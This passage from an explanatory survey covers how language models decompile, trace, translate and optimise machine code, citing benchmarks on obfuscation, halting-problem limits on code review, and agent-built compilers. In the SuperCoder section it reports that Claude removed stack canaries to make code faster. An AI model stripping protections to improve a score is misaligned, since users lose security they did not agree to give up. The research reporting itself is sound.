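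The results on the 500 MBPP programs were similar. On x86-64, Gemini-3 averaged 29%, MCTOLL 65% and ATLAS 95%. On ARM64, RetDec nearly always produced code that compiled, but under 1% of it passed the tests. When RetDec lifted x86-64 programs and the researchers recompiled the result for ARM64, 44% passed. RetDec therefore seems to misread ARM64 code, perhaps because of a single fault that affects almost every function.

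These figures also show that textual similarity can be misleading. GPT-4o's output was more similar to the reference than MCTOLL's (29% against 23%), but it passed the tests 4% of the time, compared with 62% for MCTOLL's.

### The tools' share of the result

ATLAS raised Gemini-3's average on the 164 programs from 30.2% to 94.5%. In ATLAS, a disassembler prints the instructions, and a program called angr works out which pieces of code can follow which. ATLAS uses this map to divide the function into regions, such as a loop or a branch. For each region, it looks up similar assembly in a database of about 285,000 examples, each with the matching LLVM code, and Gemini-3 writes a first draft using these examples.

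LLVM's verifier then checks the draft. ATLAS turns any error message into a specific repair, such as a corrected type, and tries again. Once the code compiles, ATLAS runs the tests and passes any failures back to the model. This continues for up to five rounds, and a function that needs all five costs about 4.5 cents.

| What Gemini-3 had | Compiles | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembly and one attempt | 45.7% | 30.2% |
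| The same, with similar examples | 87.8% | 56.9% |
| Examples and repair rounds without tests | 99.1% | 88.0% |
| Examples and repair rounds with generated tests | 98.6% | 89.5% |
| Examples and repair rounds with human-written tests | 99.2% | 94.5% |

The examples nearly doubled the share of outputs that compiled, which fits the view that the form of the language was a large obstacle. The repair rounds then corrected errors in the code's behavior. The share of working functions rose by almost 38 percentage points, but the text's similarity to the reference barely changed, from 51.0% to 51.4%.

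The 94.5% is probably too high, because ATLAS appears to use the same human-written tests for repairs and for the final score. An analyst with an unknown program has no such tests, so 88.0% is a better guide. ATLAS can also make its own tests by working out how to call the original function, running it and comparing its results with those of the lifted version. This added only another 1.5 points, and it requires running the unknown program, which for malware must be done in a sandbox.

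The choice of model still matters when the tools are the same. Within ATLAS, GPT-4o reached 38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 43% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68%. So neither the tools nor Gemini-3 alone explains the final figure. All five models predate 2026, and newer ones may rely less on the tools.

HumanEval and MBPP are well-known public exercises, so the models' training data probably included many of the solutions. Zhu and colleagues removed overlapping functions from their database of examples, but they could not do the same for the training data of commercial models. They also tested 56 longer functions, each with more than 200 instructions. ATLAS succeeded on 77% of them and RetDec on 11%.

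Even correct output rarely has the original structure. ATLAS reproduced the exact arrangement of branches and loops for 27% of the x86-64 functions, and no other method reached 6%. The original structure matters much more to someone who wants to read the result than to someone who only wants to recompile it.

### Obfuscated code

Obfuscation deliberately makes assembly hard to read, while ordinary optimisation does so as a side effect. Besides inserting junk bytes that mislead disassemblers, an obfuscator can replace an instruction with a longer sequence that has the same effect, or add branches that the program never takes. It can also use control-flow flattening, which puts the pieces of a function into one big loop, where a variable determines which piece runs next.

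Commercial obfuscators such as Themida and VMProtect translate parts of a program into a private instruction set and add an interpreter that runs those instructions. A disassembler then shows the interpreter's code, and an analyst has to work out what each private instruction means. According to Wang and colleagues, such code can grow to hundreds of thousands of instructions, more than most open models can take in at once.

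Wang and colleagues tested models on both kinds of obfuscation. For the simpler methods, binary-analysis experts wrote 450 questions and answers about 30 functions, each in its plain form and four obfuscated forms. GPT-5.4 marked the models' answers against the experts'. For the commercial products, the score is the share of private instructions whose meaning the model recovered.

| Model | Plain code | Replaced instructions | All three methods | Code Virtualizer | Themida | VMProtect |
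|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 64.5% | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 73.2% | 40.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0 | 72.0 | 59.8 | 71.0% | 29.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.2 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 43.5% | 8.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, trained | 62.0 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 59.4% | 14.5% | 49.8% |

The simpler methods had surprisingly little effect on GPT-5, which lost less than three points even with all three combined. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13 points with instruction replacement alone, but only about five with all three methods. It's hard to see why more obfuscation would help. With 30 functions in each form and a language model grading the answers, differences of this size may be partly noise.

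Themida was clearly the hardest of the commercial products, and no model recovered more than 41% of its private instructions. The success rates on the other two show that these products no longer stop language models completely. But to understand a protected program, an analyst has to know what individual instructions mean and also follow the long sequences in which the program uses them.

### What further training adds

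The last row of the table shows the gain from Wang and colleagues' training. They added a separate component that compresses assembly so that long functions take up less of the model's input. They then trained the model on explanations of plain and obfuscated code, and had it score its own attempts and learn from the better ones. Its training data did not include the three commercial products, yet it recovered 6 to 17 percentage points more of their instructions.

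The training lowered scores on HumanEval, which tests ordinary programming. The same model fell from 90% to 85%, and another model in the study, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, fell from 66% to 51%. The training also did not help with decompilation to C. The share of Qwen's outputs that compiled rose by two points, but the share that passed the tests fell from 6.9% to 6.2%.

Good training material is scarce, because few people write detailed comments on assembly. To produce more, Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *C-ing Clearly*, gave a large model both the assembly of a function and its C source, and asked it to explain the assembly. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the assembly and the explanation, without the C source. For comparison, they trained another copy of the smaller model on explanations that the large model had written from assembly alone.

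GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the model trained with C in 57% of direct comparisons and those from the other model in 41%. The researchers also asked the models to name the types of security flaw in a function. On the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect, the original model scored 3, the one trained without C scored 5, and the one trained with C scored 10. A version in which the large model analysed the C before the assembly scored 13.

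The result was less clear for a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote its own training material. It scored 18.5 with the C source and 21.4 without it. It scored higher with the C source only after Poncu and colleagues removed the explanations that failed to name the known flaw (24.0 with C, 21.8 without). So the C source helps if someone checks the explanations, and even then the model misses most of the flaws.

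Poncu and colleagues also used easier assembly than an analyst would have. It came straight from the compiler and still contained labels and descriptive function names, such as `_Z15tls1_alert_codei` for a function that handles alert codes in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Zhu and colleagues excluded models trained on such assembly from their comparison.

More training doesn't always help. Lea and colleagues trained eight models on the same 5,981 examples, nearly half of which were questions and answers from assembly manuals. They scored how close each model's answers were in meaning to reference answers, on a scale that ends at 1. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which became REx86, from 0.56 to 0.67, but lowered that of the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 0.56 to 0.47. A security team that wants to run its own model offline, as Lea and colleagues recommend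 for sensitive files, would have to test each model after training.

### From single functions to whole programs

Almost all of these results concern single functions that a disassembler has already separated from the rest of the program. A real program may contain thousands, so an analyst has to decide which to read, follow data from one to another and keep track of what they already understand. This work suits an agent, a language model that can call tools in a loop. It can decompile one function, search for every place that calls it, and go back when a guess turns out to be wrong.

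Grabowski and colleagues had models use Ghidra to look for backdoors, which are secret ways into a program. This tests skills that HumanEval-Decompile leaves out, above all choosing where to look, but it mixes the model's contribution with Ghidra's. A fair comparison would give several models the same decompiler, have one of them also work without it, and include programs without backdoors to count false alarms. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* notes that studies also make different assumptions about how involved the human analyst is, so it is difficult to assess what a model can do alone.

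An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the first step of such a process can affect the rest. One model wrote notes on code protected by VMProtect. Claude Opus 4.6 then received the notes and the original assembly and tried to work out what the private instructions meant. Working alone, Claude had recovered 144 of them. With notes from the specially trained Qwen model it recovered 148, which is too small a gain to mean much. With notes from Qwen3-Coder-Plus, a weaker model on this task, it recovered only 120, even though it could have ignored the notes and worked from the assembly.

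## Predicting what a program will do without running it

Before running generated code, a user could have a model read it and predict whether it will do any damage. To do this, the model has to work out what the code will do with particular inputs, and ideally with every input it might receive, not just describe the code in general terms.

### Tracing the nine-byte function

A trace lists the state of a program after each instruction. This is the trace of the function that returns the larger of two numbers, with the inputs 3 and 5:

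| Instruction | eax | edi | esi | Sign flag | Overflow flag | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | unknown | 3 | 5 | unknown | unknown | 0 |
| `mov eax,edi` | 3 | 3 | 5 | unknown | unknown | 2 |
| `cmp edi,esi` | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| `jge +2` | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| `mov eax,esi` | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| `ret` | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | calling code |

Because 3 minus 5 is negative, the two flags differ and `jge` does not jump.

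Suppose a reader mistakenly writes 0 for the sign flag. The flags now match, so the jump goes to position 8 and the function seems to return 3. The position, the value in eax and the answer are all wrong, even though the reader applied every later rule correctly. Some mistakes don't affect the answer. A reader who writes 4 in eax after the first instruction still arrives at 5, because the fourth instruction overwrites the 4. So a correct answer doesn't prove that the trace was correct.

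In a loop, mistakes usually persist. The stock-list function adds a product to eax on every pass, so one wrong product makes all the later totals wrong. For a list of 100 records, the processor executes 606 instructions. If a reader gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting t instructions right is p^t. The chance of getting all 606 right is therefore 55% at 99.9% accuracy per instruction, and 0.2% at 99%.

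*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the number of steps. If p is the accuracy per step, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer trace.

In one experiment, researchers gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but when it had to answer without reasoning first, its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also declined, and declined further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Models that reason in text before they answer did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn,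 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These steps were only look-ups and additions, whereas tracing a program also requires working out which instruction comes next.

### What a transformer could do in principle

Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by using a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the model compares a query with the keys to determine which values to use. If the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can retrieve those too, so its own text can serve as memory.

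Brösamle (2026) proves in *Latest Exact Match Attention* that one kind of transformer can use this memory to simulate a word-RAM, a simple computer with registers, numbered memory cells and a program made of arithmetic, branching and memory instructions. In this transformer, a query retrieves the value of the latest earlier token whose key matches it exactly, or zero if no key matches.

After each simulated instruction, the transformer writes tokens that record any change to a register, a memory cell or the position in the program. To read a register, it looks up the latest record for that register. In the trace above, eax would have two records, first 3 and then 5, and the transformer would retrieve the 5. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps times the word size in bits. For 606 steps with 64-bit words, that product is about 39,000, which the proof multiplies by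 an unspecified constant.

The theorem rebuts the objection that a transformer's design prevents it from following a program step by step. It is much less informative about existing models. Brösamle constructs the transformer's weights for one given program, so another program needs another transformer, unless the first program is an emulator that reads other programs as data. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such weights. Also, most language models use a different kind of attention, which blends the values of many earlier tokens. Brösamle did train models with exact-match attention, the largest with 834 million parameters, but trained them to recall pairs of tokens and predict ordinary text, not to execute programs.

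### What trained models do

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can execute a program by following written rules. They used a small version of C with integers, conditions and loops, and gave the models its formal semantics, the rules that define each step of execution. For `x = a + 2`, for example, separate rules cover looking up `a`, adding the numbers and storing the result.

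The researchers asked the models for either the final values of the variables or the complete trace, with every rule and intermediate state. In some tests they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". People wrote the short programs in the table (median 19 lines), and an automatic generator wrote the long ones (median 794 lines).

| Model | Final values, short programs | Same, symbols swapped | Final values, long programs | Complete trace, short programs |
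|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 69% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 55% | 17% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 15% | 0% |

Only four of the eleven models produced even one complete trace without an error. The best score was 35%, which Gemini reached with the changed symbols. One wrong rule name made a whole trace count as wrong. But on programs whose variables did not change until the last step, Gemini listed the right rules 94% of the time, so it probably had trouble following the rules and the changing values at the same time.

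A model that recognises a program can get the final values right without tracing it correctly. A reader who sees that the nine-byte function returns the larger number can answer 5 without checking the flags. Swapping the symbols made this shortcut fail, and QwQ's score fell from 98% to 7%. Machine code often requires the same attention to the rules, because a byte such as 48 means different things in 32-bit and 64-bit code.

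These models date from 2025. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer ones. Its 400 test cases use 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to difficult contest problems. Each case has a short run and a longer run of the same program. The models had no tools and had to predict the output of both runs, as well as the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in the longer run.

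| Model | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values during loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

Reasoning made the largest difference, which fits the idea that a model needs the text it writes as memory. Longer runs were harder to predict even when the code was the same. In 2,397 such comparisons in Python, 528 answers went from right to wrong as the run got longer, and 147 went from wrong to right. The longer inputs also led programs through different branches and to different kinds of output, so length may not be the only cause. On one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best model setting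 got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none.

Training a model on traces, which are records of code running, helps it predict what short programs will do. Meta trained its Code World Model on traces of Python code, and *CWM* (2025) reports a score of 87.7% on CRUXEval, which asks for the output of functions of 3 to 13 lines. Chen and colleagues point out that the traces raised a smaller version's CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9% but did not improve its ability to fix faults in real software.

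*Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) describes a model that missed changes to variables inside loops or added changes that did not happen. When a program should have failed with an error, the model sometimes traced a repaired version instead. This is a serious fault in a model used to review code, because a reviewer has to judge the code as written.

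There is little evidence on lower-level code, and no published benchmark seems to test whether models can trace x86-64 registers. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025), the best model working from a compiler's intermediate language predicted execution correctly in 59 cases, while the best model working from the corresponding C++ source did so in 131. Those models are old, but the gap suggests that the form of the code affects how well models predict its execution.

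*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if two programs always give the same result, and it includes 400 pairs of short x86-64 programs. In one pair, the first program counts the bits set to 1 in a number with a loop, and the second uses a single instruction, `popcnt`. The task requires reasoning about all possible inputs instead of tracing one. Across all four languages in the test, the best of 17 models scored 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

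### Why no reviewer can always be right

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but no model can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

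The same limit applies to predicting harmful actions. A programmer can take any program that only calculates and add a command at the end that deletes a file. The new program deletes the file if, and only if, the calculation finishes. A procedure that could always predict the deletion would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) includes memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among its examples.

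The theorem applies to people and conventional tools as well as to language models, but some programs are still predictable. The nine-byte function has no loop, so it always reaches `ret`, and anyone can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps on a given input by simulating them. A real computer has finite memory, so a program that never stops must eventually repeat a state, which could in principle be detected. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, far too many to check.

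### Rejecting what the reviewer cannot understand

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always gives a correct answer, but it allows one that sometimes answers "unknown". A reviewer could therefore approve code that it can show to be harmless and reject everything else.

Ruling out a behavior by checking what the code contains can be much easier than tracing its execution. The nine-byte function contains no system call and does not call any other code, so it cannot make the kernel delete a file, whatever its inputs. But a reviewer using this method also rejects some harmless programs. A rule against file deletion would block a program that removes only its own temporary files, and one whose deletion command is in a branch that never runs. Some checkers reject fewer harmless programs because they confirm only that code stays within its own memory.

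Sultan and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off with 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. The models had to predict whether each program would stop on every input. A correct "stops" earned 2 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong "stops" lost 32. Under these rules, "stops" has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right.

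The researchers then collected ten answers per program from the same model and recorded "unknown" unless all the answers that gave a verdict agreed. Qwen3-32B's competition score rose from 225 to 2,895, but it now gave no verdict on 23% of the programs. GPT-5 gave no verdict on only 3%, and its score of 3,520 would have placed it second among the competition's tools.

Ten matching answers from one model don't prove that the answer is correct, because they can all contain the same mistake. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Having a model reject programs it can't reliably predict is safe only if it can identify those programs, and nothing guarantees that it can.

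### What reading can contribute

Reading code before running it is still worthwhile because it can prevent damage. A model may notice that a script deletes the wrong folder or sends a file to an address unrelated to the task. It can also list the files and connections the code seems to need, so the user can block access to everything else. If the code is hard to follow, the user can ask for a simpler version.

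What a program does can depend on a file's contents or a server's reply, which a reviewer may never have seen. A mistaken approval does nothing to limit the program, whereas confinement restricts it while it runs, whether or not anyone predicted its behaviour correctly. If a script unexpectedly tries to delete the user's photographs, a sandbox with no access to them will stop it, even if a reviewer had called the script harmless.

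## Writing assembly and executable bytes

Writing machine code takes more precision than reading it. A description of a function can be useful even if it names the wrong register, but a program that uses the wrong register will usually crash or return a wrong result. In most experiments, the model writes assembly and an assembler converts it to bytes. The model still has to choose valid instructions, keep track of what each register holds and follow the calling convention.

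### From C to assembly

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, tested whether a general model could replace a compiler. Their benchmark, CompilerEval, has 20 small C programs for tasks such as multiplying matrices, rotating an image and filtering sound. A model received the C code for the main calculation and wrote the assembly. The researchers put this into a template that contained the rest of the program, ran it, and compared the result with that of a version built by an ordinary compiler.

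Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, produced a correct program in 27.85% of attempts on x86, 32.30% on RISC-V and 35.02% on ARM. The researchers think x86 was hardest because its instructions are more complex.

They also counted 18,375 error messages from all four models. About 88% appeared before the program could run. Invalid instructions accounted for 40% of the messages and invalid registers for 11%, while 3% reported a wrong result. These counts don't show how often each mistake made a program fail, because one bad file can produce many messages, and a program that never runs can't give a wrong result. All four models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

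Systems built for the task have done much better. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts, from 2021 and 2022, in which researchers trained models on C programs and the matching compiler output. Accuracy was low, and typically 0% for optimised code. *LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 a larger model with similar training reached 91%.

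LEGO-Compiler uses general models without further training and divides the work into small steps. For the stock-list function, the model would first work out that each record is eight bytes long, with the count four bytes after the price. It would then assign each variable a place in memory, split the function into blocks, such as the loop and the code before it, and translate each block separately. Because assembly is a linear list of instructions, the system can mostly join the blocks by placing them in order. Other programs check several of the steps, for example by comparing the model's record sizes with those from ordinary development tools.

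With this method, models correctly compiled over 99% of the functions tested from ExeBench, a large collection of real C functions, and 97.9% of those from AnsiBench, a set of standard benchmark programs. Advanced models asked to translate whole functions directly failed on one that was only about 200 lines long. The method's scores are probably too high, like those of ATLAS, because the system appears to use the same tests for repairs and for scoring. The project aimed only for correct translation, not fast code.

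### Instruction sets that models have rarely seen

A model that writes x86-64 assembly may be reproducing patterns from its training data. To make this less likely, *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) used 92 tasks from five programming games, most of which have their own small instruction sets. The models received a description of the instructions and had up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure.

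In one game, SIC-1, the only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps if the result is zero or negative, so even addition has to be built from subtractions. To add x to y, a program can subtract x from a memory cell that holds zero, which leaves −x, and then subtract −x from y.

The researchers tested 14 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Gemma-4 31B solved 56 of the tasks, while nine models solved fewer than a quarter. In all five games, the most common result of a first attempt was a program with invalid syntax, which happened 41% of the time in a game about wiring circuits and 89% of the time in SIC-1.

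Feedback helped some models a great deal. On the 31 tasks in SIC-1, Phi-4-Reasoning went from 1 solved task to 24, and Gemma-4 went from 2 to 13. Many of the early failures probably came from the unfamiliar notation, and the models could solve the problems once they knew how to write the solutions down. Even with feedback, no model solved any of the ten tasks in BOX-256, where a program has to draw a picture in the same memory that holds its own instructions.

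Pola and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 grade each model's plan and finished program separately, from 0 to 3. In SIC-1, plans averaged 1.71 and programs 0.77. In the circuit game, the averages were almost equal, at 2.60 and 2.54, partly because a solved task automatically received full marks for both.

The researchers left out closed commercial models because these show too little of their reasoning to analyze later. The results therefore cover fairly small open models, and the strongest commercial models might do considerably better.

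### Translating programs for another processor

A company may want to run an old x86 program on ARM computers after losing its source code. In *Guaranteed Guess*, Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate x86 assembly into ARM assembly. They compiled about 1.3 million C and C++ programs for both processors to get matching pairs for training. They also added common instruction and register names to the tokenizer, so that `ldr`, an ARM instruction that loads a value from memory, became one token instead of two.

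The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests on ARMv8, the 64-bit generation of ARM. The short programs are C versions of the 164 HumanEval exercises, and the 65 longer ones have between 85 and 5,751 lines.

| Model | Short, `-O0` | Short, `-O2` | Longer, `-O0` | Longer, `-O2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.3% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
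| Guaranteed Guess, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.4% | 45.1% | 49.2% | 15.4% |

The trained model is a version of the Qwen model in the second row, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training. Companies usually optimise the software they release, so the `-O2` columns are more realistic. Twelve of the longer programs failed because the x86 code and its translation together were too long for the model. In other failures, the model mixed up registers, left out functions or wrote jumps to labels it had never defined.

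The "guarantee" in the title refers to testing, not to proof. The tests ran more than 97% of the lines in the original programs.

*No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter way to check translations. The system disassembles an x86-64 program and cuts it into snippets, usually one to three instructions long, with no branch in the middle. GPT-4 translates each snippet into ARM assembly. Then angr, which ATLAS also uses, runs both versions with symbols in place of numbers to produce a formula for each result. A solver looks for any input that would make the formulas differ. If it finds none, the snippets are equivalent for every input, not just the tested ones. If the versions differ, GPT-4 receives the details and tries again, up to five times.

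Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but checking equivalence is manageable for a few instructions without loops or branches.

The system then turns each verified translation into a general rule that can be applied without a language model. For example, it could replace the registers in `add rax,rdx` and its ARM translation with placeholders, and use the result for any two registers. The system collected 3,149 rules for less than $130, and people wrote another 68 for cases where GPT-4 had failed.

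Liu and colleagues translated 23 programs this way, including compression tools and a JSON library. On a small ARM board, the translated programs took between 1.03 and 1.86 times as long as versions compiled directly for ARM. QEMU, a free emulator that translates programs while they run, took up to 34 times as long, partly because many of the tests were very short and QEMU had to start translating again each time. On a server processor, the commercial translator ExaGear was faster than the new system on five of the programs.

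The proof covers each snippet but not the whole program, which the researchers checked with ordinary tests. They assumed that the disassembly was correct and that no snippet affected another in a hidden way. They limited the system to single-threaded C programs, excluded one of the two main sets of x86 floating-point instructions, and left C++ for later work.

### Making compiled code faster

An optimising compiler applies rules that have to be safe for every program, so it often misses the fastest possible code. Superoptimisation is the search for a faster program with the same behaviour. In earlier research, it worked only for short code, usually 2 to 15 instructions without a loop.

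Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, tested whether language models could speed up the assembly code of contest programs, which averaged 130 lines. They gave each model the C source and the assembly that the GCC compiler had produced at `-O3`, and asked for a faster version. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The reward was the speed-up over GCC's version if an attempt passed every test, and zero otherwise.

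| Model | Assembles | Passes all tests | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 1.13× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.9% | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.0% | 51.5% | 1.43× |
| SuperCoder (Qwen after training) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.46× |

A failed or slower rewrite counts as a speed-up of 1, because the user can keep GCC's version. Among correct answers alone, Claude's were on average about 1.8 times as fast as GCC's code and SuperCoder's about 1.5 times. SuperCoder still had the higher overall average because it was right much more often. With eight attempts per program and the fastest correct one kept, its average speed-up rose to 1.93.

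The pass rates don't measure how well a model writes assembly from scratch, because a model that returned GCC's assembly unchanged would pass every test. When Wei and colleagues gave SuperCoder only the C source, none of its output assembled, and other models, including Claude, also did much worse. The researchers concluded that language models can improve a compiler's output but can't yet replace the compiler.

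Some rewrites may also have been less safe than the originals. The researchers found that Claude had removed stack canaries in some cases. A stack canary is a value that a function checks before it returns, to detect whether something has overwritten part of its memory. Removing the check saves a little time and doesn't affect a test with ordinary input. The study could not separate the effects of different changes, so it's unclear how much of the speed-up came from removing protections like this.

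Models can also work alongside a compiler. Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, built an agent that can rewrite a program in C, LLVM's intermediate language or assembly, and can call parts of the compiler between rewrites. On average, its programs ran 1.25 times as fast as those from the compiler Clang at `-O3`.

One example is a function that counts the 1 bits in every number from 1 to k and adds up the counts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the intermediate code, it replaced the inner loop with a built-in bit-counting operation, a change the compiler hadn't made. The compiler then arranged the code to process several numbers at once, which Claude hadn't done. But Claude made a much larger improvement in the C version, where it replaced the loop over all the numbers with a formula for each bit position. When k is one million,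 this reduces a million passes to about 20.

The researchers also suggest that models make more mistakes in assembly because their training data contains less of it. Assembly makes up 0.08% of The Stack, a popular collection of code for training models, while C and C++ together make up 13%. This shortage is partly avoidable, since anyone can produce more assembly by compiling source code, as Heakl and colleagues did.

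### Writing the bytes directly

In all of these experiments, models had to write text for another program to read or assemble. A model that writes bytes must also do the assembler's work, including calculating jump distances.

In the nine-byte function, the jump `7D 02` comes before the two bytes it skips, `89 F0`, so a model has to write the jump distance, `02`, before it writes those bytes. If it writes `01` instead, the jump lands on an invalid instruction.

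The stock-list function needs more counting. Its first jump skips eight instructions, totaling 24 bytes, to reach `ret`. The jump is encoded as `7E 18`, where 18 is hexadecimal for 24, so the model has to work out the instructions' total length before it writes any of them. The jump at the end of the loop, `75 EF`, is easier because it goes back over 17 bytes that the model has already written. EF stands for −17.

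If the programmer now adds a three-byte instruction inside the loop, both jumps stay the same in assembly because they refer to labels. In machine code, the first has to become `7E 1B` and the second `75 EC`.

In x86-64, a conditional jump with a one-byte distance reaches at most 127 bytes forward or 128 bytes back. Longer jumps need a six-byte form with a four-byte distance. Switching to the longer form moves all the code after it by four bytes, which can push another jump over the limit. Assemblers handle this by going through the code repeatedly until none of the lengths change. A model can't revise bytes it has already output unless the surrounding software allows it.

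Function calls and references to stored data also contain distances or addresses. The header of an executable file gives the positions and sizes of the file's parts, so changing the length of the code can make the header wrong too.

A model that reasons before it answers can avoid some of these problems by writing the assembly first, noting the length of each instruction, working out the distances and then copying out the bytes. But it may make an error at any step, and an assembler does the same task almost instantly with far fewer errors.

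### How errors add up

The formula for tracing a program also applies to writing one. If errors are independent, the table gives the chance that every instruction in a program is right.

| Accuracy per instruction | 100 instructions | 1,000 instructions | 10,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At 99.9% accuracy per instruction, a model would write a correct 1,000-instruction program about 37% of the time. To have an even chance of writing a correct million-instruction program, it would have to average no more than about one error per 1.4 million instructions.

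Real errors are not independent. A model that has misunderstood the calling convention will make the same mistake in many places, and one wrong instruction length can send several jumps to the wrong address. Some errors are harmless because the program never uses the wrong value. The table shows how quickly small error rates add up, but for these reasons it doesn't predict how a particular model would perform.

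Checking a program in parts can greatly reduce how much code a model has to write. Suppose a program has 10,000 instructions, the model gets each instruction right 99.9% of the time, and a checker can always tell whether code is correct. If the checker can judge only the finished program, the model will need about 22,000 attempts on average, writing about 220 million instructions. If it can judge blocks of 100 instructions, each block will need about 1.1 attempts on average, and the model will write only about 11,000 instructions in total.

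No real checker is perfect, but this helps explain why LEGO-Compiler and the system by Liu and colleagues divide programs into small pieces. It also shows why a bare string of bytes is hard to repair. If a test fails, the model has to find and correct the fault, then update every distance the correction affects.

### Agents that use a compiler

An agent can avoid most of these difficulties by writing source code and calling a compiler. The compiler, assembler and linker choose the instructions and calculate the distances and addresses. If the source code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler rejects it and usually reports the line, so the agent can correct the code and try again.

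The agent also has less to write in C than in assembly. In the stock-list function, the two lines of the C loop compile to six instructions, and the same C works on ARM and RISC-V without changes. The agent can still misunderstand what the user wants or write code that deletes the wrong folder, and such a program compiles without an error.

Agents can even write a compiler. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in Rust. He said they worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

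*The New Compiler Stack* distinguishes between using a model as a translator, which writes the output itself, and as a generator, which writes a program that does the translating. The survey found few good examples of generators for core compiler tasks. Carlini's project is a large example. Generators are useful because people can inspect and test the program once and then use it many times. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, whereas a model may make a new mistake each time it translates.

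The agents depended heavily on an existing compiler. When they started compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve a file in that selection, so each agent could work on a different bug.

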